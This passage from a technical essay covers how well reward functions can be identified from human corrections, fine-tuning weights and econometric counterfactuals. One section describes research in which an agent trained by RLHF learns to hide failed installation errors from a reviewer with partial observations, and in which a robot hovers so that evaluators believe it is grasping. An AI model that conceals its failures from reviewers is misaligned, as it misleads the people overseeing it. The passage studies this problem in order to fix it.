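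More comparisons would make the 3 more precise but wouldn't shrink these intervals. Each interval's width is the range of α multiplied by the log of the base model's odds between the two answers. It is zero if the base model gives both answers equally often, and grows as the odds become more lopsided.

This is a serious problem for long answers, whose log-probabilities can differ a lot. Suppose two 100-token answers have average log-probabilities of −1 and −1.2 per token. The totals are −100 and −120, so with α between 0.5 and 1.5, r0 favours the first answer by 10 to 30. A residual of 3 in favour of the second answer would change the ranking only if α were below 0.15. Adding r0 to the residual for answers like these means assuming either that α is very small or that corrections of this size hardly ever change which answer is best. Neither seems very plausible if α comes from a range like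 0.5 to 1.5, so we doubt that such a range suits language models.

### Telling the two cases apart

An engineer's extra reward for driving in the right-hand lane is clearly a residual. It doesn't penalise crashes because the base policy already avoids them, so a car trained on it alone might stay in the lane and hit the car in front. A request to make an answer "a bit shorter" is similar. Comparisons are harder to classify. Reviewers told to pick the better answer overall should judge by U, but those with a list of the current model's known faults may mark down only the faults on it.

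Developers could check which kind of feedback people are giving by replacing the base model and collecting feedback on the same answers in the same way. The learned reward should stay the same if people judge the answers' full merits, but if they mark only what needs to change, it should shift to reflect how the new base model's strengths and weaknesses differ from the old one's.

A list of features like MEReQ's can also help identify α, but only when people's full choices are available. Suppose the only feature on the list is whether an answer cites a source, and only C cites one. The residual must then be equal for A and B. The base model gives A twice as often as B, so r0 is 0.69α higher for A than for B, and U must differ by the same amount. If people chose A over B 80 percent of the time, U would be 1.39 higher for A, so α would have to be 2.

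In the running example, people split evenly between A and B. This implies α = 0, so no positive temperature fits both the data and the list. Either the base model's preference for A reflects nothing that people want, or the list is missing a feature. If the data contain only the residual, this test doesn't work, because (0, 0, 3) has equal values for A and B at every α.

### The scale hidden in β

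Developers who fine-tune a language model don't usually set α, but under the residual reading their choice of β has the same effect as an assumption about it. Fine-tuning gives the policy

π1(y) ∝ exp([rR(y) + β log π0(y)]/β).

Since log π0 equals r0/α up to a constant, this is the softmax policy for the objective

**(β/α) · r0 + rR,**

with temperature β. At β = 1, fine-tuning counts r0 twice if α is 0.5, once if α is 1, and only a third of it if α is 3. The fine-tuned model gives C 69 percent of the time in all three cases, although A is the better answer when α is 3. Only β = α gives r0 and rR equal weight.

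Developers usually choose β for other reasons. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 makes the model's answers less varied, but also halves the weight on r0. Residual Q-learning has separate settings for the new policy's temperature and the weight on log π0.

It still doesn't determine what that weight should be. Li and colleagues weight r0 by ω, which gives log π0 a weight of ωα. They acknowledge that α is inaccessible, so they tune the product ω′ = ωα instead. This is reasonable if ω expresses how much of the old behaviour the developers want to keep. But if people want exactly r0 + rR, then ω is 1 and ω′ has to equal α, which is a property of the base model that developers can't choose.

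Tuning also requires a score. In simulation, researchers wrote the original reward, so they can check whether the corrected policy still does well on it. When r0 is unknown, they have no such score. Pronovost and colleagues report near-optimal results when the weight on the KL penalty varies by one to two orders of magnitude. That is encouraging for emergency stops, where the base policy only has to choose among behaviours that nobody stops. But in the three-answer example, the base model's preferences compete directly with the correction, and varying α over a sixfold range is enough to change the best answer.

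Developers can avoid this problem by asking people which of several fine-tuned models gives the best answers overall. These judgements are about U, so they add information that the original corrections lacked. If people recorded only a residual of (0, 0, 3) and then judged A better than C overall, α would have to be above 1.67.

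## Predictions that hold whatever the base objective is

In the two-room example, the correction made the robot move at random, whether its original reward was for being in the office or for arriving there. Econometricians call a prediction about behaviour after some change a *counterfactual*. A counterfactual is identified if every reward function that fits the data gives the same prediction, which can happen even when the reward function isn't identified.

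Aguirregabiria (2005), in *Another Look at the Identification of Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, argued that researchers can predict some effects of a new policy without knowing people's utility function. A 2007 version about retirement also covered the effect on welfare. These results apply to changes that add a known amount to people's payoffs. Norets and Tang (2014), in *Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models*, and Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2014) extended them to decisions with no final period. Both papers also showed that behaviour is generally not identified after a change in how states evolve. Kalouptsidi and colleagues then worked out when behaviour is identified for almost any change.

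### Where the unknown rewards drop out

Pick one action as a reference. Write r_a for the list of rewards for action a in every state, p_a for the list of its probabilities, and F_a for the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. With a temperature of 1, the earlier formula for the reward becomes

r_a = log p_a + (I − γF_a)V,

where I is the identity matrix and V lists the values of the states. The same equation for the reference action gives V = (I − γF_ref)⁻¹(r_ref − log p_ref). Substituting this into the first equation gives

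**r_a = M_a r_ref + b_a**,

where M_a = (I − γF_a)(I − γF_ref)⁻¹ and b_a = log p_a − M_a log p_ref.

An observer who knows the choice probabilities, the discount factor and the effects of actions can calculate M_a and b_a. Only r_ref is free, with one number per state. For the robot, let the reference action be the one that ends in the kitchen. The equations are then

- r(go to the office) = 1.5 r(stay in the kitchen) − 0.5 r(go back);
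- r(stay in the office) = 0.5 r(stay in the kitchen) + 0.5 r(go back) + 1.

If both kitchen rewards are 0, the office rewards are 0 and 1, which is the reward function for being in the office. If the reward for going back is −2, the office rewards are 1 and 0, which is the reward function for arriving.

Now suppose that each action's reward changes from r_a to H_a r_a + g_a. The vector g_a holds known amounts, and the matrix H_a rescales the old rewards. Let M̃_a and b̃_a be the new versions of M_a and b_a. The new behaviour has to satisfy the same kind of equation, so

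b̃_a = (H_a M_a − M̃_a H_ref) r_ref + H_a b_a + g_a − M̃_a g_ref.

The left side determines the new choice probabilities, and r_ref is the only unknown on the right. The new behaviour is therefore identified exactly when

**H_a M_a = M̃_a H_ref** for every action a.

If the change only adds known amounts, H_a and H_ref are identity matrices and M̃_a equals M_a, so the condition holds. If the effects of actions change, M̃_a usually differs from M_a and it fails. Kalouptsidi and colleagues cover many other cases:

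| Change | Behaviour after the change |
|---|---|
| Add known amounts to rewards | Identified |
| Multiply all rewards by one positive factor | Identified |
| Multiply the rewards of different actions by different factors | Not identified |
| Multiply rewards by a factor that varies by state but not by action | Identified only if actions have special effects |
| Remove an action, with the same states and effects | Identified |
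| Add an action | Identified only if its rewards and effects are suitable combinations of those of existing actions |
| Change the effects of actions, or the discount factor | Identified only if M_a stays the same |

They also prove that few changes to rewards are safe unless you check how actions affect states. Among changes that rescale, combine or add to rewards, the safe ones are adding known amounts, multiplying every reward by the same factor, and adding the same number to every reward.

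Rescaling only some rewards can lead to different predictions under the two reward functions, as the robot example shows. If we double every reward, the robot goes to the office 70 percent of the time and stays there 95 percent of the time under both. If we halve only the reward for going back to the kitchen, the robot still stays in the office 79 percent of the time under the first reward function, where that reward is 0. Under the second, the reward rises from −2 to −1, and the robot stays only 62 percent of the time.

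All of this assumes softmax choice, or at least a known distribution for the unseen influences on choices. Norets and Tang relaxed that assumption and demonstrated their method on a classic model of when to replace bus engines. They found that the assumption can affect the estimated payoffs considerably, but that in most states it can have little effect on predicted behaviour after a change.

### Behaviour without welfare

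Correctly predicting how someone will respond to a change doesn't establish whether the change is good for them. When we double all the robot's rewards, both reward functions predict the same behaviour, but the value of being in the office rises by 1.65 under the first and falls by 0.35 under the second. It falls under the second because that function penalises leaving the office, and doubling the rewards increases the penalty.

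Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that the welfare effect of a change in rewards is identified when the change adds known amounts to them, but not when it multiplies them by a factor other than 1. Identifying a welfare effect therefore requires more than predicting behaviour does, even though both use the same model.

Comparing two policies under the *same* reward function is easier. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that the log of the observed choice probabilities can stand in for the unknown reward. Potential shaping shifts every policy's total reward by the same amount, because all the policies start from the same distribution of states, and this shift cancels when we subtract one total from another. So an observer can work out how much better one policy is than another without knowing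 the reward, as long as the discount factor and the effects of actions stay the same.

### A subsidy for a firm

Kalouptsidi and colleagues simulated a firm that decides each period whether to be active in a market. It pays 9 to enter, pays a fixed cost of 5.5 in each later period it stays active, and receives a scrap value of 10 when it leaves. Demand can be high, medium or low. Researchers know the firm's choices and its profit before fixed costs, but not the entry cost, fixed cost or scrap value. They usually handle this by assuming that one of the three is zero.

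Setting the scrap value to zero gives an estimated entry cost of −0.5, as if the firm received money for entering. Setting the fixed cost to zero instead gives an estimated entry cost of 113.5 and a scrap value of 120. Both sets of estimates fit the firm's behaviour perfectly.

Suppose a government subsidises entry, either by paying 0.9 or by covering 10 percent of the entry cost. The true entry cost is 9, so the two subsidies are equal. The table shows what each version of the model predicts.

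| Prediction | True model | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of entering when demand is low: | | | |
| No subsidy | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Subsidy of 10 percent | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| Chance of staying when demand is medium: | | | |
| No subsidy | 80.9% | 80.9% | 80.9% |
| Subsidy of 0.9 | 69.6% | 69.6% | 69.6% |
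| Subsidy of 10 percent | 69.6% | 81.4% | 0.4% |
| Gain in value for a firm outside the market when demand is low: | | | |
| Subsidy of 0.9 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Subsidy of 10 percent | 5.5 | −0.3 | 89.8 |

The false assumptions don't harm predictions about the fixed payment, but they make predictions about the percentage subsidy badly wrong. The first estimate of the cost is negative, which turns a ten percent subsidy into a tax, so it predicts less entry. The second estimate is 113.5, which makes the subsidy huge, so it predicts that the firm will keep entering and leaving to collect it.

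The warning about changed environments has an exception in the same simulation. Kalouptsidi and colleagues changed how demand evolves from one period to the next, and all three models still gave the same predictions. This is because demand affects only the part of profit that the researchers already know, and the firm's actions don't affect demand. But Aguirregabiria and Suzuki changed the evolution of a state that affects the unknown costs, and their predictions went in the wrong direction.

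### Crops and a fertiliser tax

The second application uses real data on US farmland. Each year, the owner of a field decides whether to plant crops, and the cost of planting depends on how long the field has been without them. Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated these costs once by assuming that leaving a field without crops has no switching cost, and once without that assumption, using farmland sale prices to measure the value of owning a field. The sale prices led them to reject the assumption of no switching cost, although using prices this way requires assumptions about the land market.

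They then asked two questions. One was how much cropland would eventually increase if crop returns rose permanently by 10 percent. Both estimates give a long-run elasticity of 0.57, so cropland grows by about 0.57 percent for each 1 percent rise in returns. The data identify how returns affect choices, so raising returns by 10 percent is like adding a known amount to the payoff from growing crops.

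The other question was about a fertiliser tax. Leaving a field fallow for a year lets the soil recover, so a farmer needs less fertiliser afterwards. Kalouptsidi and colleagues modelled the tax as an increase in the cost of replanting a field that had crops the year before. They set the increase to a tenth of the benefit of a fallow year, which depends on the unidentified switching costs. The first estimate predicts that the tax increases cropland by 32 percent, while the second predicts a decrease half as large.

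The average estimated costs per acre explain the disagreement. Under the first estimate, planting costs $722 after a year of crops and $2,584 after a fallow year. The fallow year seems to do harm, so a tax based on its benefit becomes a subsidy of about $186. Under the second, the costs are $1,229 and $1,119, which implies a tax of about $11. The second prediction makes more economic sense, but the averages behind it are weak evidence because their confidence intervals are very wide ($804 to $2,700 and $284 to $4,020). The example is stronger evidence that an assumption with no effect on one prediction can reverse another.

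### Corrections as additive changes

We can apply these results to fine-tuning. The derivation here is ours, because the economists don't discuss base models. A residual reward rR changes the objective from r0 to r0 + rR, where r0 is the unknown payoff above and rR is the known amount g. The effects of actions stay the same, so the free part of r0 drops out, which is why residual Q-learning works without r0.

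KL-penalised fine-tuning also passes the test. It optimises (β/α) · r0 + rR, which multiplies all of r0 by the same factor. The resulting behaviour is therefore the same for every r0 that fits the base model at a given α.

Not every instruction to a model has this form. Penalties of 0.01 per word and 1 per emergency stop are known amounts, but "Be twice as reluctant to delete files" is a percentage change in something nobody has measured. The problem arises even when the model gives a single answer to a prompt. With α = 1, both (0, −0.69, −1.79) and (5, 4.31, 3.21) are valid base rewards for A, B and C. If we double the reward for C alone, it becomes −3.58 in the first case and 6.42 in the second, so C is either the worst answer or the best. Doubling all three rewards keeps the same order in both cases. Developers who want more reluctance to delete files should state the penalty for each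 deletion.

Similarly, developers can predict the effects of some changes to an agent's tools better than others. If they remove a tool and nothing else changes, they can predict what an agent with the same objective would do by using log π0 as the reward and optimising over the remaining tools. If they add a tool, the base model's probabilities usually don't show how much reward using it would earn.

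Developers may also want an agent to treat one group of users as it already treats another. They can safely do this by replacing all the rewards for the first group with those for the second, provided both groups respond to the agent's actions in the same way. Replacing the rewards for only one action is unsafe because the reward for a single action has no fixed level.

Calling a correction "known" also assumes that we know its size relative to the noise in choices. The economists set the temperature to 1, which gives payoffs the same unit as the noise in people's choices. For a base model, that unit is α, so a correction of 3 is an addition of 3/α in that unit. If the reward were r0 + (0, 0, 3), the same kind of chooser as the base model would choose C 69 percent of the time if α is 1, but only 23 percent of the time if α is 3. The developers still know what their fine-tuned model will do,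 because they choose β, but they don't know whether it behaves as that chooser would.

In the running example, fine-tuning lowers the average of log π0 from −0.90 to −1.82, which, by the result from van der Laan and colleagues, reduces base reward by 0.92α. It also raises the average residual reward from 0.30 to 2.07, a gain of 1.77. If (0, 0, 3) is only the residual, the fine-tuned model is therefore better than the base model when α is below about 1.92 and worse when α is above it. No other feature of r0 affects this comparison.

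Corrections learned from people must also be complete enough to treat as known. Comparisons of single answers leave a constant undetermined for each prompt, so they don't meet this requirement when a model adds up rewards over several turns.

### Moving to a new environment

An additive correction no longer gives a definite prediction when the effects of actions change along with the reward. If the office door is jammed, for example, the robot tries the door 50 percent of the time under one reward function and 73 percent under the other. A developer who uses log π0 as the reward gets a third answer, 59 percent. Residual Q-learning with a correction of zero would also give 59 percent, and its output would not show that the other two answers were possible.

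This problem affects conversations and tool use but not single answers. One way around it is to assume more about the reward. Kang's *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* considers rewards that depend only on the state. Such rewards are identified up to a constant if constant potentials are the only ones whose shaping term is the same for every action. The two-room environment meets this condition, but the robot's reward can't depend only on which room it is in. If it did, the robot would choose the office equally often from both rooms, but it does so 59 percent of the time from the kitchen and 79 percent from the office.

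Rawat and Rust describe adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a method meant to separate a portable reward from the potential. In one experiment, researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A policy from an older imitation method failed completely, but the robot learned to crawl using the reward learned by AIRL. However, AIRL is guaranteed to separate the reward from the potential only if actions have deterministic outcomes and rewards depend only on the state. When rewards depend on actions, AIRL can shift value between the reward and the potential, so it needs an extra assumption. In a 2026 study of serialised fiction, for instance, researchers assumed that a reader who quits gets a reward of zero.

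We can also observe behaviour in more than one environment. Rawat and Rust report a proof that two environments identify the reward up to a constant if the effects of actions differ enough between them. In the robot example, jamming the door creates enough of a difference. If the robot tries the jammed door half the time, the rewards for trying it and for staying in the kitchen must be equal. The first equation for the robot then implies that going back to the kitchen earns the same reward too, so only a constant added to every reward remains undetermined. This assumes that trying the door earns the same reward whether or not it opens.

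A second environment doesn't always help, though. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives a case in which optimal demonstrations in one environment leave a strictly larger set of possible rewards than demonstrations in another. A reward learned from the more informative environment works in both, while one learned from the less informative environment can fail in the more informative one. How informative an environment is depends on which differences between courses of action it makes possible. Someone with a limited budget for human feedback therefore has to choose both which environments to collect it in and what to ask.

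Even after developers settle on one reward, they have to estimate it and then use it in a new environment. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies how errors carry over. The obvious method estimates the reward in the original environment, then treats it as correct when finding a policy for the new one, so any remaining error in fitting the original data feeds directly into the new policy's values. The paper's alternative solves the equations for both environments together. This cancels the main effect of that error, but doesn't remove errors in the estimated effects of actions.

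They tested both methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 possible treatments. The new environment had different patient dynamics, a different discount factor and a different temperature. With 2,500 expert treatment records, solving the equations together cut the average squared error in the value of patient states from 83.4 to 6.7. Regret fell from 0.171 to 0.168, so the much better value estimates improved treatment decisions only slightly.

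Both methods also fixed in advance the reward for giving no treatment. Hao and colleagues state that they study what happens after someone has chosen one reward from those that fit, and they prove that both methods have the same target. If the assumed reward for no treatment is wrong, more data will bring both methods closer to the wrong answer.

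## When the model of the human corrector is wrong

More data also leads to the wrong answer when developers misunderstand how people's wishes turn into corrections. If developers know about a weakness in the corrections and include it in their model, the identified set may get wider, but it still contains the intended objective. If they ignore the weakness, the set can stay small and exclude the intended objective, with no sign of the error in the data.

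### Seeing only part of what happened

People who review an AI agent often see a log or a final answer, and not everything the agent did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a reviewer who sees observations o and forms a belief B(s|o) about the sequence of events s behind them. If G(s) is the total reward of a sequence, the reviewer compares averages of G under that belief:

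P(o preferred to o′) = σ((BG)(o) − (BG)(o′)).

In their example, an agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for programming graphics cards. The driver alone is worth 1, and both together are worth 11. A failed CUDA installation brings the total to −4 if the error shows in the log and −5 if the agent hides it. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. When only the driver appears in the log, the reviewer thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped there or hidden a failure, and so values that log at −2.

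| What the agent does | True average | Average as the reviewer sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Ordinary RLHF treats the last column as the truth, so the agent learns to hide errors. Unlimited comparisons would only make developers more certain of the wrong return. Here the agent stops hiding errors only if the reviewer's suspicion is above five sixths.

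If developers know the reviewer's beliefs, they can do better. Lang and colleagues prove that the feedback then determines the return up to a constant and a linear subspace, which they call the *ambiguity*. A return G̃ fits the feedback exactly when

**G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ.**

Here im Γ contains every return that some reward function on states could produce, and ker B contains every change in return that averages to zero under the reviewer's beliefs, whatever the reviewer sees. A change that belongs to both sets alters what the reviewer wants without altering their feedback.

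For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. If the reviewer thinks the two cases are equally likely, the feedback determines only the average of their returns. Returns of 11 and 11 fit the feedback, but so do 1 for success with error messages on and 21 for success with them off. Under the second pair, hiding errors has an average return of 8 and showing them has an average return of −1.5. The set of objectives consistent with the feedback now includes the true one, along with others that reward concealment.

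Lang and colleagues tested four cases with a simulated reviewer. Ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while accounting for the reviewer's beliefs found it in three cases. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors because of the remaining ambiguity. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, since it also had some ambiguity left. In another of their examples, no ambiguity remains because the rewards of individual states must add up consistently across all the sequences the reviewer can tell apart.

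Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a reviewer's beliefs as a list of features and how strongly each seems to be present, since real reviewers don't hold a probability for every possible sequence of events. They cite an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand hovered in front of a ball and evaluators thought it was holding the ball. Developers who know the evaluators believed this can attribute their praise to grasping rather than hovering.

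Feedback determines the return if linear combinations of people's beliefs include every feature combination that can occur. If people believe that every grasp they see is also gentle, their feedback determines only the sum of the rewards for grasping and gentleness, so the reward for a rough grasp could be anything.

Developers don't know people's real list of features either. Lang and Forré prove that a different list can replace it if the new list can represent every return and feedback pattern that the real one can, and has no ambiguity of its own. These requirements conflict, since a longer list can represent more but also leaves more to learn. Lang and Forré suggest building the list from the internal representations of a large AI model, but have not tried it.

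### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

When people compare two clips of behaviour, the usual model assumes that they add up the reward within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge the quality of the decisions. In one of their clips, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher summed reward because the clip ends before the crash. Their alternative scores each clip by its regret:

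regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)],

where V* is the value of a state under the best policy and Q* is the value of taking action a and following the best policy afterwards. A clip with only optimal actions has a regret of zero.

Fifty people learned the rewards of a delivery game, in dollars, and made 1,812 comparisons. The average error (log loss) in predicting their choices was 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model, against 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving people's actual choices a typical probability of 54, 57 and 50 percent, respectively. The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well.

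Even if people did add up rewards, their comparisons might not determine the best policy. Suppose a task gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every step changes no comparison between clips of equal length, but each step now earns 1, so the best policy is never to reach the goal. Comparing clips of different lengths would distinguish the two reward functions. Comparisons of one-step clips also can't identify the discount factor. Knox and colleagues prove that if people compare clips by regret instead, comparisons of all possible clips always identify the set of optimal policies.

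So what happens if people judge regret and developers assume they are adding up rewards? Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, show that the learned function is then the *optimal advantage*, Q* − V*. In the two-room example, where the robot earns 1 for each step it stays in the office, this gives:

| Action | Reward | Optimal advantage |
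|---|---|---|
| Stay in the kitchen | 0 | −0.5 |
| Go to the office | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in the office | 1 | 0 |
| Go back to the kitchen | 0 | −1.5 |

The second column is the first with potential shaping added, so the mistake makes the reward wrong but doesn't change the best policy in these two rooms. If the office door jams, though, a softmax robot using the second column tries the door 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent under the true reward.

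Estimation errors do more harm. The highest advantage in any state should be zero, but the learned value may be slightly positive in some states, and an agent that treats it as reward can then accumulate reward by looping through states. Subtracting the highest learned advantage in each state fixes this. Alternatively, the agent can choose the action with the highest learned advantage rather than treat the advantage as reward.

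The regret model has its own weakness, which is that it assumes people know the best policy. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes someone who wants a robot to reach a treasure and wrongly believes that leaving a grid on the left brings the robot back on the right. This person prefers clips in which the robot heads left. If a learner uses the regret model and knows how the grid really works, it infers a large reward on the left.

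Marklund and Van Roy score a clip by its summed reward plus V(last state), where V is the person's estimate, right or wrong, of what will follow. The learner fits both the reward and V, so any false belief about the future ends up in V, not in the reward. They prove that this method recovers the right preferences if, among other conditions, the person judges every clip by one consistent set of beliefs about the future. The method also works for people who judge clips only by adding up rewards.

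Another option is to influence people so that their comparisons fit whichever model the algorithm assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. The table shows whether the fit improved relative to a control group.

| Intervention | People per group | Summed reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's score | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
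| Teach people to calculate the score | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach it in one game and test in another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No clear change |
| Reword the question | 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Slightly, not significant |

Showing people the score is only a proof of concept, since it requires already knowing the reward. Rewording the question is practical, but the effects were small and hard to control. In a game with random outcomes, asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" moved people significantly towards a model the wording wasn't meant to encourage.

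Teaching people to calculate summed reward made their comparisons fit the summed-reward model much better, but the rewards learned from those comparisons led to worse behaviour than the rewards learned from the control group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identification problems of summed reward. Training people to follow a model removes the error in the model, but it can't make the identified set smaller than that model allows.

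For complete answers to the same prompt, summed reward and regret predict the same comparisons. The difference matters for agents and long conversations, where people may judge work before it is finished.

### Accepting the base model's draft

When people edit what a base model wrote, its output is also the default. Economists have long known that defaults change choices. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, give the example of a company where 40 percent of customers share their data if they have to opt in, and 65 percent share it if they have to opt out. They rely on four assumptions:

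- the default changes what people choose but not what they want;
- which default a person gets is random, or as good as random;
- anyone who would choose the same option under either default wants that option;
- the default never pushes anyone away from itself.

Under these assumptions, the 40 percent who opt in want to share and the 35 percent who opt out don't. The other 25 percent go along with the default, so between 40 and 65 percent of customers want to share.

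Suppose reviewers are shown either draft A or draft C, chosen at random, and may switch to the other. If 30 percent of those shown A switch to C, and 20 percent of those shown C switch to A, then half of all reviewers would keep whichever draft they were given, so the share who want C is between 30 and 80 percent.

Developers who treat every final answer as a free choice get a single number instead, and that number depends on the base model. In the running example, the base model writes A six times as often as C, and reviewers end up with C 37 percent of the time. If it wrote C six times as often as A, the same reviewers would end up with C 73 percent of the time. The learned reward would favour A in the first case and C in the second, so the developers would mistake the base model's tendencies for human preferences.

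Random drafts are important here because a base model may write C mostly for prompts where C is the better answer. Developers then can't tell how much of the acceptance comes from C being the default and how much from its quality.

Among the reviewers who would switch away from a draft, 60 percent want C. The share may be different among the other reviewers. Goldin and Reck found a strong example of such a difference in pension data, where employees who went along with the default were more likely to want the pension than those who chose for themselves.

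A better approach is to vary how strongly the default influences people without changing what they want, for example by putting some of them under time pressure. With AI drafts, developers could vary how the suggestions are presented. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which some annotators see suggested labels as a list and others see them already highlighted. If someone would accept a highlighted label but decide for themselves when given a list, the list reveals a preference that highlighting would have hidden.

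The evidence suggests that AI output can have only a weak pull on the people correcting it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who checked an AI system's annotations of tables of emissions data had only a weak tendency to report too few errors. The AI's accuracy on the first three screens made no difference to how people did on the next seven. Their attitudes to AI mattered more, with people who liked AI missing more errors. Those who disliked it made more corrections, including unnecessary ones, but were more accurate overall.

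Unnecessary corrections raise doubts about the fourth assumption, since some people may reject a draft because an AI wrote it. Suppose 10 percent of reviewers always choose C, 25 percent always choose A, 35 percent keep whichever answer is the draft, and 30 percent switch to the other answer. Then 40 percent choose C when A is the draft, and 45 percent choose C when C is the draft. Most reviewers choose A in both cases, but if everyone swayed by the draft actually wants C, 75 percent of reviewers want C. Goldin and Reck prove that such reversals are possible whenever a default can push people in both directions.

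In the threshold model of correction costs, people also keep drafts, but they always make a correction if the improvement is large enough. Someone who never considers an alternative may keep a draft no matter how bad it is.

### Corrections from people who disagree

So far "what people want" has meant a single function. Lang and colleagues also assume a single evaluator, and suggest that this is reasonable when reviewers follow a written policy. Reviewers may still differ, because a policy leaves room for interpretation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research by Maarten Buyl and others in which annotators had a lot of discretion in applying written principles and often disagreed.

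We constructed an example to show what pooling does. Suppose 60 percent of reviewers value A at 2 more than C, and 40 percent value C at 5 more than A. Each reviewer chooses by softmax with a temperature of 1. Together they choose A 53 percent of the time, which Bradley–Terry converts to a gap of 0.12 in favour of A. No reviewer has a gap close to that, and the average gap is 0.8 in favour of C. The two differ because the logistic function flattens out, so a reviewer with a strong preference chooses the preferred option only slightly more often than one with a moderate preference.

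If developers allow for disagreement, the same 53 percent gives them an interval for the average gap. If nobody's gap is more than 5 in either direction, the average could be anything from 0.81 in favour of C to 1.31 in favour of A. Both limits are sharp. For example, the average is 0.81 in favour of C when 38 percent of people prefer C by 5 and the rest prefer A by 1.76.

Asking the same reviewers the same question twice would help distinguish the two populations. If all reviewers were identical, each choosing A 53 percent of the time, they would repeat their earlier choice about half the time, compared with 87 percent of the time in the mixed population. Developers lose this information if they discard reviewers' identities.

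There may also be no reward function that fits the pooled comparisons. If a third of reviewers rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The identified set for a single reward function is then empty, so developers can at least tell that the model is wrong. In the two-group example they would not see the error, because some reward function always fits a single pair of answers.

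Even a perfect estimate of everyone's preferences wouldn't determine how to combine them. Averaging gives more influence to people with strong preferences, while voting ignores strength, and the two methods give different results here.

### How far a small error can move the answer

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that an approximately correct model of people often isn't good enough. They measure the error in a learned reward on a scale from 0, when the learned reward ranks all policies as the true reward does, to 1, when it reverses that ranking.

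They prove that small errors in the observed behaviour are harmless only if very different rewards always produce clearly different behaviour. Softmax choice doesn't meet this condition. Someone who values A at 0.01 more than C chooses A 50.25 percent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75 percent of the time, a difference of only half a percentage point.

This is often less serious than it sounds, because their measure ignores the size of the rewards. If the unit of reward is right, acting on the wrong one of these two preferences reduces the reward by only 0.01. But if choices are noisy because people are distracted, a gap that looks tiny in the data could matter a great deal to them.

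The results on discounting and on the effects of actions are harder to dismiss. Skalse and Abate show that, for almost any model with exponential discounting, even the slightest error in the discount factor can produce an error of at least 0.5.

Potential shaping explains why. If the office in the two-room example has a potential of 200, the potentials cancel at a discount factor of 0.5 and have no effect on behaviour. At 0.51 they no longer cancel, and the remainder acts like a penalty of 2 for every step that ends in the office, so a robot that would otherwise choose the office now avoids it.

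An error about the effects of actions works the same way. If the robot is assumed to reach the office half the time, rewards of 101 for success and −99 for failure average 1, but if its true chance of success is 51 percent, they average 3.

Both examples need enormous rewards that nearly cancel. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of possible rewards might avoid the problem, as long as the set still includes the true reward. For example, if developers can justify a limit of 10 on the potentials, the same error in the discount factor leaves at most 0.1 per step.

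Errors about what reviewers believe can also be harmless. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportionate error in the inferred return. The proportion depends on how well the reviewer can tell outcomes apart. Suppose outcome X is worth 3 more than Y. One log makes the reviewer believe in X with some probability, and another log makes them believe in Y with the same probability. Developers assume a probability five points too low:

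| Assumed probability | Actual probability | Inferred gap (true gap: 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 3.4 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 4.5 |
| 0.51 | 0.56 | 18 |

Better logs therefore help twice, by reducing the ambiguity and by making the remaining errors less costly.

Skalse and Abate also report that developers can get the temperature completely wrong without harm, because a wrong value only rescales the whole reward. This result applies to a reward learned from one source of behaviour. When people correct only what they want changed, an error in the base temperature α rescales r0 but not rR, so it can change which answer is best.

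## Computing the set of possible objectives and narrowing it

Most of the sets so far were small enough to work out by hand, but an objective with more than two or three unknowns needs an algorithm. The easiest case is an objective that is a weighted sum of known features, because each correction then gives a linear inequality on the weights.

In the robot arm example, a person pushed the arm 10 cm lower and 3 cm nearer. Let l be the value of each centimetre lower and n the value of each centimetre nearer, and suppose both lie between −1 and 1. The possible pairs of weights fill a square of area 4. The push implies that 10l + 3n > 0, which rules out half of the square. If a second push moves the arm 1 cm lower and 2 cm farther, then l − 2n > 0, and the remaining area is 1.1.

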